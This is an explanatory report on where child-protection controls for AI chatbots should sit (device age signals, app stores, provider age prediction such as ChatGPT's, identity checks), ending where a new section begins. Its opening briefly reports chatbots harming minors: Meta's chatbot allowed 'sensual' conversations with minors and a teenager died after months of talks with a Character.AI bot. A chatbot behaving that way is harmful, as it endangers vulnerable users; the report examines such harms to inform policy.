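# Where protective controls for AI products should sit: on the device, with the provider or tied to identity

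## What are the three places, and what jobs does a protective control do?

Children use AI chatbots, and so do adults in distress. Lawmakers and companies disagree about where the protections for these users should sit. A device-side control works through the phone or computer, using the operating system, the app store, parental-control software or the home network. A provider-side control runs on the servers of the company that offers the chatbot. An identity-linked check ties access to evidence about the real person, such as a passport, a face or a digital credential. Many of these controls depend on age assurance, which means any method of finding out whether a user is above or below an age limit.

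### One teenager, three routes

A 14-year-old might reach the same chatbot in three ways. She uses the company's app on her own phone. At school, she opens the chatbot's website in a browser on a school laptop. Some evenings, she borrows a 19-year-old friend's account.

The phone has the most points where a control can act. If her parents entered her birthdate when they set it up, the app store can block the download until a parent approves, and the operating system can pass her age bracket to the app. The provider can ask her age at sign-up or estimate it from what she types. It can also send her to an outside company that checks an ID card or a selfie.

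Much of this does not apply on the laptop. She can use a website without going through an app store, and whatever her parents entered on the phone has no effect on a machine that belongs to the school. The school's administrators now manage the device-side controls. *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), classes such machines as partially closed, meaning that the user has only limited control over the software. If the site lets visitors chat without an account, the provider has no history from which to guess her age, but it can still ask her for a document or face check.

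The friend's account is harder. If the friend proved his age with his own driving licence, the provider's records are accurate, but they describe him rather than the girl. What's missing is "binding", the term used in the international standard on age assurance, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), for the property that connects an age result to the right individual. If the girl logs in on her own phone, its age bracket may contradict the account, and the provider has to decide which to believe. If she uses the friend's phone, nothing on the device contradicts the account, so the provider has only the conversation as evidence. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* that a provider which monitors behaviour continuously can detect a younger person on an older user's account and then ask for firmer proof.

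### What the controls are for

The harms that drive the debate are sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and emotional dependence. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) cites a Reuters investigation which found that Meta's internal policies let its chatbot hold "sensual" conversations with minors. In a prominent case involving self-harm, Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her 14-year-old son had talked for months to a chatbot made by the company Character.AI before he killed himself. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* recounts her testimony and reports, citing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure is not limited to children.

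Emotional dependence is the least settled of the three. It arises mainly with companion chatbots, which can sustain a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. In a survey of US students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, those who turned to AI in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Neither survey can show whether the chatbot made things worse or whether unhappy young people seek it out. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from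 other researchers suggest that both happen.

Minors are therefore only part of the population at risk. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) is about support from chatbots. An adult who is suicidal, or who relies on a chatbot in place of other people, is also vulnerable, and even a perfect age check would let them through.

### Assess, signal, enforce

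A protective control has several parts, which can sit in different places. Winecoff and Cooper (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance*, divide age assurance into three steps: assessing the user's age from some source of information, signaling the result to whoever will act on it, and enforcing the protection by refusing access or changing what the user gets. The same steps describe controls unrelated to age. For example, a provider that looks for signs of crisis in a conversation is also assessing the user, and must then do something with the result.

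On the web, a common arrangement works like this. The user visits the site, which redirects the browser to a specialist age-checking company. That company asks for an ID document, a selfie or a live video, decides whether the user is old enough, tells the site yes or no, and sends the user back. The site usually has no need to know which kind of evidence the user gave. Here an outside company assesses and signals, and the provider enforces. Other divisions of labour are just as possible:

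| Arrangement | Assess | Signal | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone that a parent sets up | Parent enters a birthdate | Operating system sends an age bracket to the app | Provider applies its settings for teenagers |
| App-store block | Parent or store sets an age category for the account | The result can stay within the store | Store withholds the download |
| Outside age check | Specialist company examines a document or face | Company sends a yes or no | Provider admits or refuses the user |
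| Provider acting alone | Provider judges age from account data and conversations | The result stays within the company | Provider changes how the chatbot responds |

The choice between device, provider and identity applies separately to each step, so one control can combine all three. In a design that Lueks and colleagues describe, a user proves her age once to a trusted body and receives a digital credential. Her phone stores the credential and later sends websites a cryptographic proof of age. The evidence is about identity, the device sends the signal, and the provider still has to act on that signal.

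Many parties can assess age, but enforcement can happen in fewer places. Winecoff and Cooper note that operating systems and app stores can only allow or block an app as a whole. They cannot block a chatbot's romantic role-play while leaving its help with algebra available. The provider has to do that, no matter who assessed the user's age. The control is only as effective as its weakest step, so even the most careful passport check protects nobody if the provider ignores the result.

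### Four ways to assess an age

Self-declaration means that the user or a parent states an age and nobody checks it. A birthdate that a parent types into a new phone counts as self-declaration, even if the parent is honest. This method has survived in the United States because of how people read the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. The Act's obligations depend on a company's "actual knowledge" of a user's age, and Transformer explains that, under the prevailing reading, a company can treat a user as old enough if the user ticks a box.

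Self-declaration is nearly free of error if nobody lies, but the check exists because some children will. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, yet in a survey of 1,211 young Americans, summarised in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The figures don't show how these children got access, and some may have sat beside a parent or used a product with a different age limit. Still, the figures suggest that a stated minimum age keeps few children out by itself.

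Age verification establishes age from a reliable record. The user may show a document, or a bank or government agency that already knows the user may vouch for her. The result is precise, but a 14-year-old often has no document to show. With a limit of 18, only adults need to prove their age, whereas a limit of 13 or 16 requires proof from children. This is one reason Rescorla and colleagues consider limits below 18 harder to put into practice.

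Age estimation uses a physical trait, usually the face. Anyone with a camera can use it, but it cannot reliably separate people just below the age limit from people just above it. Age inference uses behaviour or account data, such as what a user writes about or when she is online. OpenAI calls its version age prediction. Users don't have to do anything for inference, but it requires a history, so it is of little help on the first visit.

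Not everyone defines these last two terms the same way. The ISO/IEC standard counts the analysis of behaviour as estimation and keeps "inference" for verified facts that imply an age, such as holding a credit card that only adults can get. A law or company statement that mentions age inference may therefore mean analysing someone's chats or checking their credit card.

### Two ways to be wrong

A missed minor is a child the control treats as an adult, and a misclassified adult is an adult it treats as a child. The first is a false negative and the second a false positive if "positive" means "this is a child". Some vendors use "positive" to mean "this is an adult", so Rescorla and colleagues use "false accept" and "false reject" instead.

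For any given system, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose a face-scanning system admits everyone whose estimated age is 18 or more. Many 17-year-olds will pass. If the operator raises the threshold to an estimated 25, few will, but the system will wrongly reject a large share of people aged 18 to 24. Better technology can reduce both errors, but the trade-off remains. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no feasible system could keep out all minors without also blocking large numbers of adults.

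A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many minors and adults a control will misclassify. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the control correctly classifies 90% of each group, it misses 10 minors and treats 90 adults as minors. Half of the 180 people it treats as minors are therefore adults.

Repeated attempts also matter. Some errors are systematic. A person who looks old for her age will look old every time. Other errors are random and vary with the lighting or camera angle, so a 15-year-old whom the system usually takes for 17 will sometimes pass for 18. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 41% of the time. The operator can limit attempts only by keeping track of people who have failed an age check, many of whom are children.

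### Keeping children out, or changing what they get

How much harm an error does depends on what happens at the enforcement step. Gatekeeping blocks access to a whole app or service because of the user's age, while safer defaults let minors in with settings that protect them. A misclassified adult loses the service under gatekeeping, at least until she can prove her age. Under safer defaults, she gets a more cautious chatbot than she is entitled to. The 14-year-old has a strong reason to get round a block but, as Rescorla and colleagues argue, less reason to get round settings that do not spoil the service for her.

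Garcia asked the senators for gatekeeping, with proper age verification so that nobody under 18 can use chatbots. 5Rights (2026), a children's rights organisation, calls blanket bans "a blunt use of age assurance" and objects that they relieve companies of the duty to design products suitable for children. Winecoff and Cooper also favour safer defaults, partly because these might get people used to complying with age limits over time. That is a reasonable hope, though they don't measure this effect in their brief. The two approaches can overlap, since a provider can block a single feature, such as sexual role-play, and leave the rest of the product open.

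### Why chatbots fit older rules badly

Lawmakers wrote many existing age rules for websites that hold a collection of material someone could review and label. A Texas law, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, requires age verification on sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. By September of that year, more than 20 states had similar requirements, most with a threshold of this kind.

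A chatbot has no such stock. It generates each reply on request, as Tech Policy Press observes, and the same request can produce different replies, so there is nothing to classify in advance and no total from which to calculate a one-third share. A regulator could count past replies instead, but the share would then depend on what people asked. A chatbot could write explicit text for every child who asked for it and still stay far below the threshold if most of its other users asked about unrelated subjects.

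The UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age assurance, without setting a percentage, from services that allow access to pornography and other material harmful to children. The regulator, Ofcom, can require it for part of a service. Ofcom has confirmed that the Act covers chatbots but conceded in 2025 that it was not settled how they should comply. Legislators have also introduced bills that address chatbots directly.

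Protecting teenagers is harder because they use the same kind of product for both homework and comfort. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 57% had used chatbots to find information and 54% for schoolwork, compared with 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In a JED Foundation survey that NPR reported a year later, nearly two-thirds of respondents used them both for schoolwork and either as companions or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. The questions differ too much to show a trend, since JED's category would include a student who is nervous about a chemistry test. A control that blocks access to the whole product removes homework help along with romantic conversations, while a filter inside the product has to judge each reply and will sometimes be wrong.

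### Five yardsticks

This report compares controls in all three places by the same criteria. Resistance to circumvention is how hard it would be for the 14-year-old to get past a control, alone or with help from a parent or an older friend. Accuracy depends on how often the control mistakes minors for adults, or adults for minors, when nobody is trying to fool it. These errors include adults who lack the right document or a working camera, because the control will treat them as children even if they are obviously adults.

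Privacy depends on what a control reveals about its users, and to whom. Resistance to surveillance creep is separate because it concerns what happens to a system once people are used to it. Winecoff and Cooper warn that systems built to establish age can come to be used for advertising, profiling or fraud detection where the law sets no clear limits.

The last criterion is accountability, or who has to answer when the protection fails. This is harder to settle when the steps are split between several parties. If a parent enters the wrong birthdate, the operating system passes it on and the provider relies on it, each can blame another. Winecoff and Cooper would hold the app's developer responsible regardless of who did the assessing, much as a restaurant is responsible for the food it serves even when a supplier caused the problem.

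## What can a control on the phone or computer do?

Apple and Google, whose systems run nearly all smartphones, have both built a way for a phone to send an app its user's age bracket. This age signal is the newest device-side control, and several US states now require some version of it. Older controls mostly block access. An app store can refuse a download, and parental-control software or a home network can cut off an app or website. Phones can also run classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, to check images for nudity. All of these controls work poorly with chatbots because they have little or no access to the conversation.

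### How an age signal reaches the chatbot

Suppose the 14-year-old's mother sets up her daughter's phone. She creates a child's account and enters the girl's birthdate, which the system stores. When the girl first opens the chatbot's app, the app requests her age range through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one piece of software uses to request data or actions from another. The system checks whether the mother has allowed sharing, then returns the girl's age range without her birthdate. The app sends this to the provider's servers, which generate the chatbot's replies, and the provider can then switch off romantic role-play for the girl's account.

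Apple's *Declared Age Range* documents an interface through which an app can request a user's age range. According to the trade site PPC Land, the app can name up to three ages, which divide users into as many as four ranges, each at least two years wide. An app that names 13, 16 and 18 gets the brackets in California law: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. The reply contains either a range or a notice that the user declined to share one. It can also include which parental controls are on.

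Google provides its equivalent through the Play Store rather than Android itself. According to Google's *Understand age signals responses*, it returns the same four brackets by default, and a developer can replace them with up to three minimum ages. Google is introducing the signals by region. Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* gives 17 March 2026 as the start date for Brazil, and Texas followed for accounts created after 28 May. Google was preparing a global rollout at the end of July, according to Android Authority's *Google Play's got a new system for letting apps deliver age-appropriate experiences* (2026).

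Parents control the sharing for a child's account. On an iPhone, they can share the child's age range with an app always, never, or only after the phone has asked the child. On Android, they choose in Family Link, Google's app for supervising children's accounts. Other users decide for themselves unless the law makes sharing compulsory. Where it does, according to Google's *Request age signals*, the app doesn't ask for permission, and a user whose age is unverified has to visit the Play Store to verify it or set up parental supervision before the app can get a signal.

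When sharing an age is voluntary, the provider has to decide how to treat people who decline. If they get the adult chatbot, a teenager with an unsupervised account can reach it by tapping "no". If they get the teenage version, adults who would rather not share their age lose features.

### Where the age comes from

The evidence behind a bracket can be weak or strong. Google attaches a label to show which:

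| Label | What lies behind the age |
|---|---|
| Tier A | The user gave it to Google, which may or may not have confirmed it |
| Tier B | A parent or guardian manages it |
| Tier C | Google assessed it from a credit card, email address, selfie, government ID or tax ID |
| Tier D | Google checked it with a digital ID, or with a government ID and a selfie together |

Google returns Tiers C and D only where the law requires verification. Elsewhere, according to examples in Google's documentation, Tier A includes both an adult who has verified his age with a digital ID and chooses to share it, and a 14-year-old who entered a false birthdate on an unsupervised account. A chatbot provider there can't tell the two apart. Apple says its age data is declared by the user or a parent and may have been confirmed with a payment card, an ID or another method. The trade publication Biometric Update reports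 that in Brazil, Apple's reply also includes the method.

Self-declaration is weak, but less so on a phone than on a website. Rescorla argues in *How not to mandate device-based age assurance*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork, that this is because a parent may be making the declaration. A parent who doesn't want parental controls can leave them off, but if the age question is compulsory, avoiding an age signal requires entering a false age for the child.

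This doesn't help if the teenager sets up the phone herself. Biometric Update gives the example of a 15-year-old who enters a fake date of birth on a new phone. Even if the age is correct, a factory reset erases it and lets whoever is holding the phone set it up again. In Educated Guesswork, Rescorla proposes requiring a passcode to reset the phone. Some parental-control modes, including Apple's Screen Time, already offer this kind of protection, but as far as he could tell, none of the mandates require manufacturers to turn it on when the user is under 18.

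Age brackets also go out of date. An Alabama law generally limits routine checks to one every 12 months, because an app that checked every day could work out a user's birthday from the date her bracket changed. Apps therefore learn of a bracket change six months late on average, according to Educated Guesswork. Until then, a chatbot would go on treating some 18-year-olds as 17.

The app also has to determine which state's rules apply. The operating system usually has the phone's location, but only around half of apps have permission to read it. Rescorla suggests that the operating system should send the state along with the age range. Google does part of this by letting an app check whether compulsory sharing applies to a particular user.

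### California's version

California's Digital Age Assurance Act will make the signal compulsory from 1 January 2027. Lawmakers passed the Act in 2025 and amended it in 2026 through AB 1856. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) describes a system in which parents configure a device to send an age bracket that doesn't identify the child. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), requires operating systems to ask for the age of a device's "primary user" at account set-up. App developers must request the bracket when someone downloads and launches their app. Operating-system providers have until July 2027 to add the question to devices set up before that year.

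A developer must treat the signal as the main indicator of a user's age unless it has its own "clear and convincing" information that the user is older or younger. This exception could matter a great deal for chatbots, because what users tell them about school, friends and family can suggest their age. It isn't clear whether such remarks would qualify. The law's examples are ages that an account holder has supplied, and a remark about ninth-grade homework is weaker evidence than that.

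Supporters of device signals point out that one answer about a user's age can serve many services. All Tech Is Human's *The Promise and Limits of Device-Level Age Attestation* contrasts this with platform-by-platform checks, which leave families to manage verification across dozens of sites. A large network of pornography sites went further in an open letter, asking US lawmakers to put age checks into operating systems instead of requiring them from each site. AVPA, the trade body for age-verification companies, objects in *Why “Device-Only” age checks are a False Choice for lawmakers* (2026) that the two kinds of check do different jobs. Both sides have money at stake, but the trade body has a point about chatbots, because only the provider can change the replies.

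### Blocking the download

An app store can refuse to install an app until a parent agrees. Utah, Texas and Louisiana have passed laws that require this, but California doesn't require it, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*. The Texas law, as Winecoff and Cooper describe it, requires the store to establish a user's age category when they create an account, link a minor's account to a parent's and obtain the parent's consent. When the 14-year-old tries to download the chatbot, the store sends her mother a request and doesn't install the app until her mother approves it.

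The mother has to decide from the app's description and age rating, before her daughter uses it. The store doesn't receive the conversations that follow. Where the law requires it, Google's interface lets a parent revisit the decision by approving or declining a "significant change" to the app. Adding a romantic companion to a study app would be an obvious candidate, but a parent would hear of it only if the developer reported the change.

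Apple has argued against checking everyone's age at the app store. Biometric Update quotes a company paper that compares the store to a shopping mall, where the shop that sells alcohol asks for ID but the food court doesn't. Apple's newer checks in Brazil, Australia and Singapore fit that argument, because they confirm that users are adults when they want to download apps rated 18+. The comparison works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because the same app can offer both romantic role-play and help with algebra. A parent who blocks the app to prevent the role-play also blocks the algebra help.

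### Parental controls

Parents can already do much of this without a new law. Truth on the Market's *A Cure Worse Than the Scroll* (2026) describes how they can use an iPhone's controls to limit screen time, restrict websites, approve downloads, block explicit content and confine messaging to approved contacts. Google offers similar tools. With these tools, the girl's mother could limit her daughter to half an hour a day with the chatbot, or remove it. She could see that her daughter had used the app, but not whether she had discussed algebra or suicide with the chatbot. The list of approved contacts wouldn't restrict these conversations, because it covers messages between people and the chatbot has its own app.

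Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, argues that these tools already give parents at least as much control as an app-store mandate would, and leave the choice to them. Some computer scientists support this approach. Reason (2026) quotes an open letter whose signers want lawmakers to help parents block unsuitable apps and content locally, so that services don't have to check ages. The blogger giovanh (2026), in *OS-Level Age Attestation is the Good One*, also argues from the privacy side but sees a gap in the existing tools. Filters are reactive, so a parent has to find and block one source after another. Compliant browsers and app stores could act in advance on a signal that the parent sets once.

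An optional parental control protects only the children whose parents find it and switch it on, and these may not be the children at greatest risk. A compulsory age question adds little if most parents already use the controls, but if few do, it could reach many families that the present tools miss. Surveys of phone ownership, which both researchers and lawmakers cite, don't measure how many parents have turned the controls on.

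### Network filters and classifiers

A filter on the home network checks the sites a device tries to reach against a list of blocked ones. Encryption hides the conversation, so at most the filter can detect that the girl's phone has connected to a chatbot company's servers. Newer technologies conceal even that. DNS over HTTPS encrypts the request a device sends to look up a site's address, and Encrypted Client Hello hides the site's name as the connection opens. The filter also stops working when she switches from the home Wi-Fi to mobile data. In Educated Guesswork, Rescorla reads the evidence as showing that filters based on lists don't work very well anyway, since they block some harmless sites and miss some harmful ones.

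A Utah law, SB 104, nevertheless requires devices to contain a filter and to turn it on automatically for minors. The filter only has to cover obscene material that users reach through the manufacturer's own browsers or search engines. A chatbot's own app appears to fall outside that definition, and another company's browser certainly does. Legislators in South Carolina proposed a filter that would cover all browsers, but nobody knows how to build one that works reliably, because a computer runs programs from many developers and one program can't dependably control what the others display.

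A classifier examines the content itself. To make a nudity detector, developers train a model on labelled pictures so that it can score new ones from their pixels. If the score is above a threshold, the phone blurs the picture or shows a warning. This can all run on the phone, so the picture doesn't have to leave it. A lower threshold catches more nudity but also flags more harmless pictures, such as holiday photos. Even a classifier that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless images would give the user two false alarms a day on a phone that displays 2,000 such images daily.

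An image classifier could catch an explicit picture that a chatbot generates if the app submits its pictures for checking or the operating system inspects the screen. It cannot check text. Developers could build a similar model for written conversation, but because phones normally keep each app's data separate, the model would have to run inside the chatbot's app, with the provider's cooperation, or read whatever is on the screen, which raises surveillance concerns well beyond chatbots. Emotional dependence would still be hard to detect from single messages, since a message such as "Good night, I missed you today" may be a warning sign only when it is repeated over many nights.

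### Browsers, shared devices and old phones

The girl can avoid most of these controls by opening the chatbot in a browser. App stores don't control websites, and websites have no standard way to request an age bracket. Educated Guesswork describes two ways to create one. The browser could send the bracket with every page request, or the site could ask for it through an API, as apps do. Browser makers would have to build either one, and most of the laws and bills don't require them to. A New York bill, S8102A, would require websites to request a signal that browsers don't yet supply.

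Many pornography sites label their pages "Restricted to Adults", and software on the device can then block those pages for children. This works for a site that consists of adult material. If a chatbot company labelled its whole site, the software would also shut out teenagers who wanted help with homework, and without a label it would block nothing.

An earlier version of AB 1856 covered online services as well as apps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed that expansion until legislators dropped it, and still dislikes the underlying Act. The final law covers some browser use. Once a company has received a signal from the girl's phone, it must generally apply what it knows to accounts on its website too. If she has only used the browser, the company has no signal to apply because she hasn't downloaded anything.

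Shared devices cause a similar problem, because the signal describes the device's main user, not the person holding it. If a family shares a tablet under the father's account, the chatbot receives "18 or over" for everyone. The California law imposes no liability when someone other than the main user uses a shared device.

Children who are given old phones may be using outdated software. More than 40% of Android devices run versions that no longer receive security updates, according to figures from the analytics company AppBrain that Rescorla cites in Educated Guesswork. Android 9, released in 2018, still accounted for 4%. He doubts that Google could get a new interface for age signals onto such phones. Google may partly avoid this problem by sending its signals through the Play Store, which it can update separately from Android. That won't help when a teenager buys a second-hand phone and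 sets it up herself, because she answers the age question.

### Computers and open-source systems

Device-side controls are weakest on desktop and laptop computers. Their owners can install programs from almost anywhere, including browsers that ignore the parental settings, and can usually reinstall the operating system and answer the age question again. Rescorla therefore expects self-declared age signals to be ineffective on desktops. The interfaces are also less mature there. Pinkney, in *Declared Age Range API*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, quotes a developer whose age request worked in an iPhone app but always returned a "not available" error on a Mac.

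Open-source systems such as Linux are the extreme case, because anyone may change the code. A user with some skill could delete the age question or make the computer report every user as an adult. There may also be no company for a regulator to deal with. The California Act applies to any person or entity that "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system, and Educated Guesswork asks whether a volunteer who contributes to Debian, a version of Linux, would be personally responsible. The developers of MidnightBSD, a small operating system, and DB48X, a calculator program, responded by forbidding their use in California.

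AB 1856 exempted open-source distributors from the duties of an operating-system provider, such as asking for the user's age. The Assembly passed the final version by 69 votes to 0 on 27 August 2026, and the governor signed it on 10 September. The Act's definition of a provider now excludes anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. The exemption does not apply to the separate duties of app stores and app developers.

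That wording may exempt more than its supporters intended. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) pointed out shortly before the signing that the clause exempts the distributor rather than the product, and that distributing an open-source application is enough to qualify. Microsoft and Google both distribute open-source software, so they could try to claim the exemption for Windows and Android. No court had interpreted the clause by then, and its wording didn't change before it became law. A court might well read it more narrowly, since the broad reading would free two of the Act's most obvious targets from having to ask for ages. On either reading, the Act doesn't require a signal from a teenager's Linux laptop. Winecoff and Cooper add that the exemption doesn't address the other technical problems with desktops.

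### The case for concentrating on phones

Winecoff and Cooper accept that computers are a poor place for these controls and would limit the duties of operating-system providers to mobile devices. They argue that a protection is worthwhile if it substantially reduces harm, even if some children get past it, and that most of the harm occurs on phones. They cite a survey in which 95% of US teenagers had access to a smartphone. In the UK, Ofcom found that 90% of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds said their child went online with a mobile phone, compared with 59% for a laptop.

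An age signal is also harder to tamper with on a phone than on a computer, because most people get their apps from the store that came with the phone and never alter the operating system. To make computers equally resistant, lawmakers would probably have to restrict what software people can run on them. Much of the burden would fall on programmers and businesses, many of which rely on open-source systems.

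This argument is stronger for social media than for chatbots. Much of Winecoff and Cooper's case rests on features such as infinite scroll and night-time notifications, which do the most damage on a device a teenager carries everywhere. A long conversation with a chatbot is much the same on a laptop. More than half of American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork, and many presumably do that work on a computer. The British figures cover internet use in general, so they don't show which device children use for chatbots, but 59% is a large share to leave with an easy alternative. The girl with a carefully configured phone and a school laptop would have a different chatbot on each, unless the provider recognised her account or worked out her age itself.

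## How well can an AI provider tell who is a child?

OpenAI estimates its users' ages from the way they use ChatGPT, and began rolling out this age prediction to consumer accounts in January 2026. Unlike a phone maker or an app store, OpenAI can act on the result by changing individual features and replies. But these protections depend on classifying users correctly, and OpenAI's system has mistaken adults for minors and minors for adults.

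### How ChatGPT predicts an age

OpenAI predicts users' ages with a classifier that uses information about an account instead of a picture. The company's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four inputs: how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user stated. A more recent help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation.

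None of these signals is strong evidence on its own. Someone who asks about ninth-grade algebra at four in the afternoon may be a pupil, a parent or a teacher. If the account is also unused during school hours and used all day in the holidays, the user is more likely to be a pupil. The model combines many such signals into one estimate. OpenAI says ChatGPT defaults to the safer version when the estimate is uncertain or there is too little information.

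OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into the teenage version. If a user gives an adult birthdate, the age prediction can override it. A 14-year-old who signs up honestly is therefore placed in the teenage version without any prediction. If she claims to be 19, placing her there depends on the prediction, which works only once her account has some history.

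### Appeals and later predictions

When the system moves users into the teenage version, they keep their accounts and get an email and a prompt to verify their age. Adults who want the full version back have to verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both.

In January, OpenAI promised that misclassified adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to fix the mistake. Its help page now attaches conditions. Adults can verify their age at any time if an updated prediction has moved them out of the full version, but for other users the option depends on the account. In late 2026, a fault in the mobile apps also showed the verification button to people who couldn't use it.

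Predictions can change as an account builds up history. After some months, OpenAI may catch a minor it first missed, but it may also move an adult it had classified correctly into the teenage version. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its owner has proved his age.

That is convenient for adults, but it ends the monitoring that could reveal a younger person on a borrowed account. If the 14-year-old's friend has verified his age, OpenAI no longer looks for signs of hers when she uses his account.

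### What changes in the teenage version

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate app or model, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, an independent assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of the advocacy group Common Sense Media. OpenAI turns these features on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

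ChatGPT shows teenagers fewer dangerous viral challenges, less graphic violence and less material that promotes extreme dieting, and it restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play. A setting called "Reduce sensitive content" is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off.

Other changes concern how the chatbot talks. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. With these users, the model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm and disordered eating, and encourage offline relationships. The August update added that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. These rules are harder to enforce than a ban on explicit text, because emotional dependence rarely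 shows in a single reply.

The teenage version also has a study mode for schoolwork, which gives hints and questions instead of the answer. Reminders direct students to it when they seem to be looking for a shortcut. Other reminders suggest taking a break, and OpenAI says it shows no advertisements on these accounts.

A parent can get some control over a child's use of ChatGPT by linking their accounts. Either of them can send the invitation by email, according to Consumer Reports. The parent can then switch off features such as image generation and memory of past conversations, and set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode. The parent can't read the child's conversations, but OpenAI may send an alert if it detects signs of self-harm, an eating disorder or another serious danger.

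The link between parent and teenager is voluntary for both, and the teenager can end it at any time. Before testing the new version, the Youth AI Safety Institute warned that parental controls on social media had failed to help most families because people didn't understand or use them. A teenager without a linked parent still gets the filters and the behaviour rules, but nobody receives alerts about her.

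### The 12% figure

The accuracy of age prediction became more pressing in October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed allowing verified adults to use ChatGPT for erotica. The best-known error figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report on this "adult mode". OpenAI's system was at one point mistaking about 12% of minors for adults, according to Engadget's summary of the report, *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Around 100 million teenagers were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof.

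The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the advisers had unanimously opposed the plan at a briefing in January 2026. They thought that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would find a way to use the feature.

Adult mode would make it more harmful to mistake a minor for an adult. ChatGPT currently refuses to write erotica for anyone, so a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult loses only the extra protections for minors. With adult mode, she could also gain access to erotic chat. OpenAI had planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026 but postponed it in early March. The Decoder reports that technical problems and internal concerns contributed to the delay. Later that month, The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial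 Times, described the plan as shelved indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date on 6 September, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The 12% figure describes the system at one moment, and the system may have improved since. The Youth AI Safety Institute complains that OpenAI has published no safety data for individual features, so parents and outside evaluators cannot check. The figure may also hide large differences between users. Teenagers who state their real age are easy to classify, but those who enter an adult birthdate give the model a false signal. If the 12% covers both groups, the system probably misses more than 12% of the teenagers who lie.

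There is no comparable figure for adults, but some have complained. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, some of them paying subscribers, whom the system had placed in the teenage version. Several resented having to prove their age with a selfie, and one threatened to cancel his subscription and delete his account if OpenAI asked for one. These complaints show that the error happens but not how often, because people whom the system classified correctly have no reason to post about it.

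### What the percentages mean for a billion users

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose 100 million of them are minors. If the system misses 12% of them, it treats 12 million children as adults and puts the other 88 million in the teenage version.

Errors in classifying adults matter just as much to the result, because there are nine times as many adults as minors. If the system wrongly classified 5% of adults as minors, 45 million adults would join the 88 million minors in the teenage version, and minors would make up only 66% of its users. If it misclassified 1% of adults, only 9 million would join, and the share of minors would rise to 91%.

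The table shows the trade-off between the two errors at three thresholds for an imaginary system with the same billion users. The system's scores are assumed to form one bell curve for minors and another, equally wide, for adults, spaced so that the middle row matches the example above.

| Evidence needed to restrict a user | Adults misclassified | Minors missed | Minors as a share of the teenage version |
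|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 million (1%) | 31 million (31%) | 88% |
| Moderate | 45 million (5%) | 12 million (12%) | 66% |
| Weak | 90 million (10%) | 6 million (6%) | 51% |

In this example, if OpenAI moved the threshold to cut the adult error rate from 5% to 1%, it would misclassify another 19 million minors as adults. To reach 1% and still miss only 12% of minors, OpenAI would need a better model or more information about its users.

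The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An adult misclassified as a minor can still use most of ChatGPT, which is a reason to accept weak evidence that someone is a minor. If OpenAI introduced adult mode, it would have a stronger reason to avoid missing minors, but misclassified adults would also lose more. Appeals can reduce the number of misclassified adults. If half of the 45 million in the middle row proved their age, minors would make up 80% of the teenage version's users, but 22.5 million people would have had to give Persona a selfie or an ID to correct OpenAI's mistake.

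### Testing whether teen mode switches on

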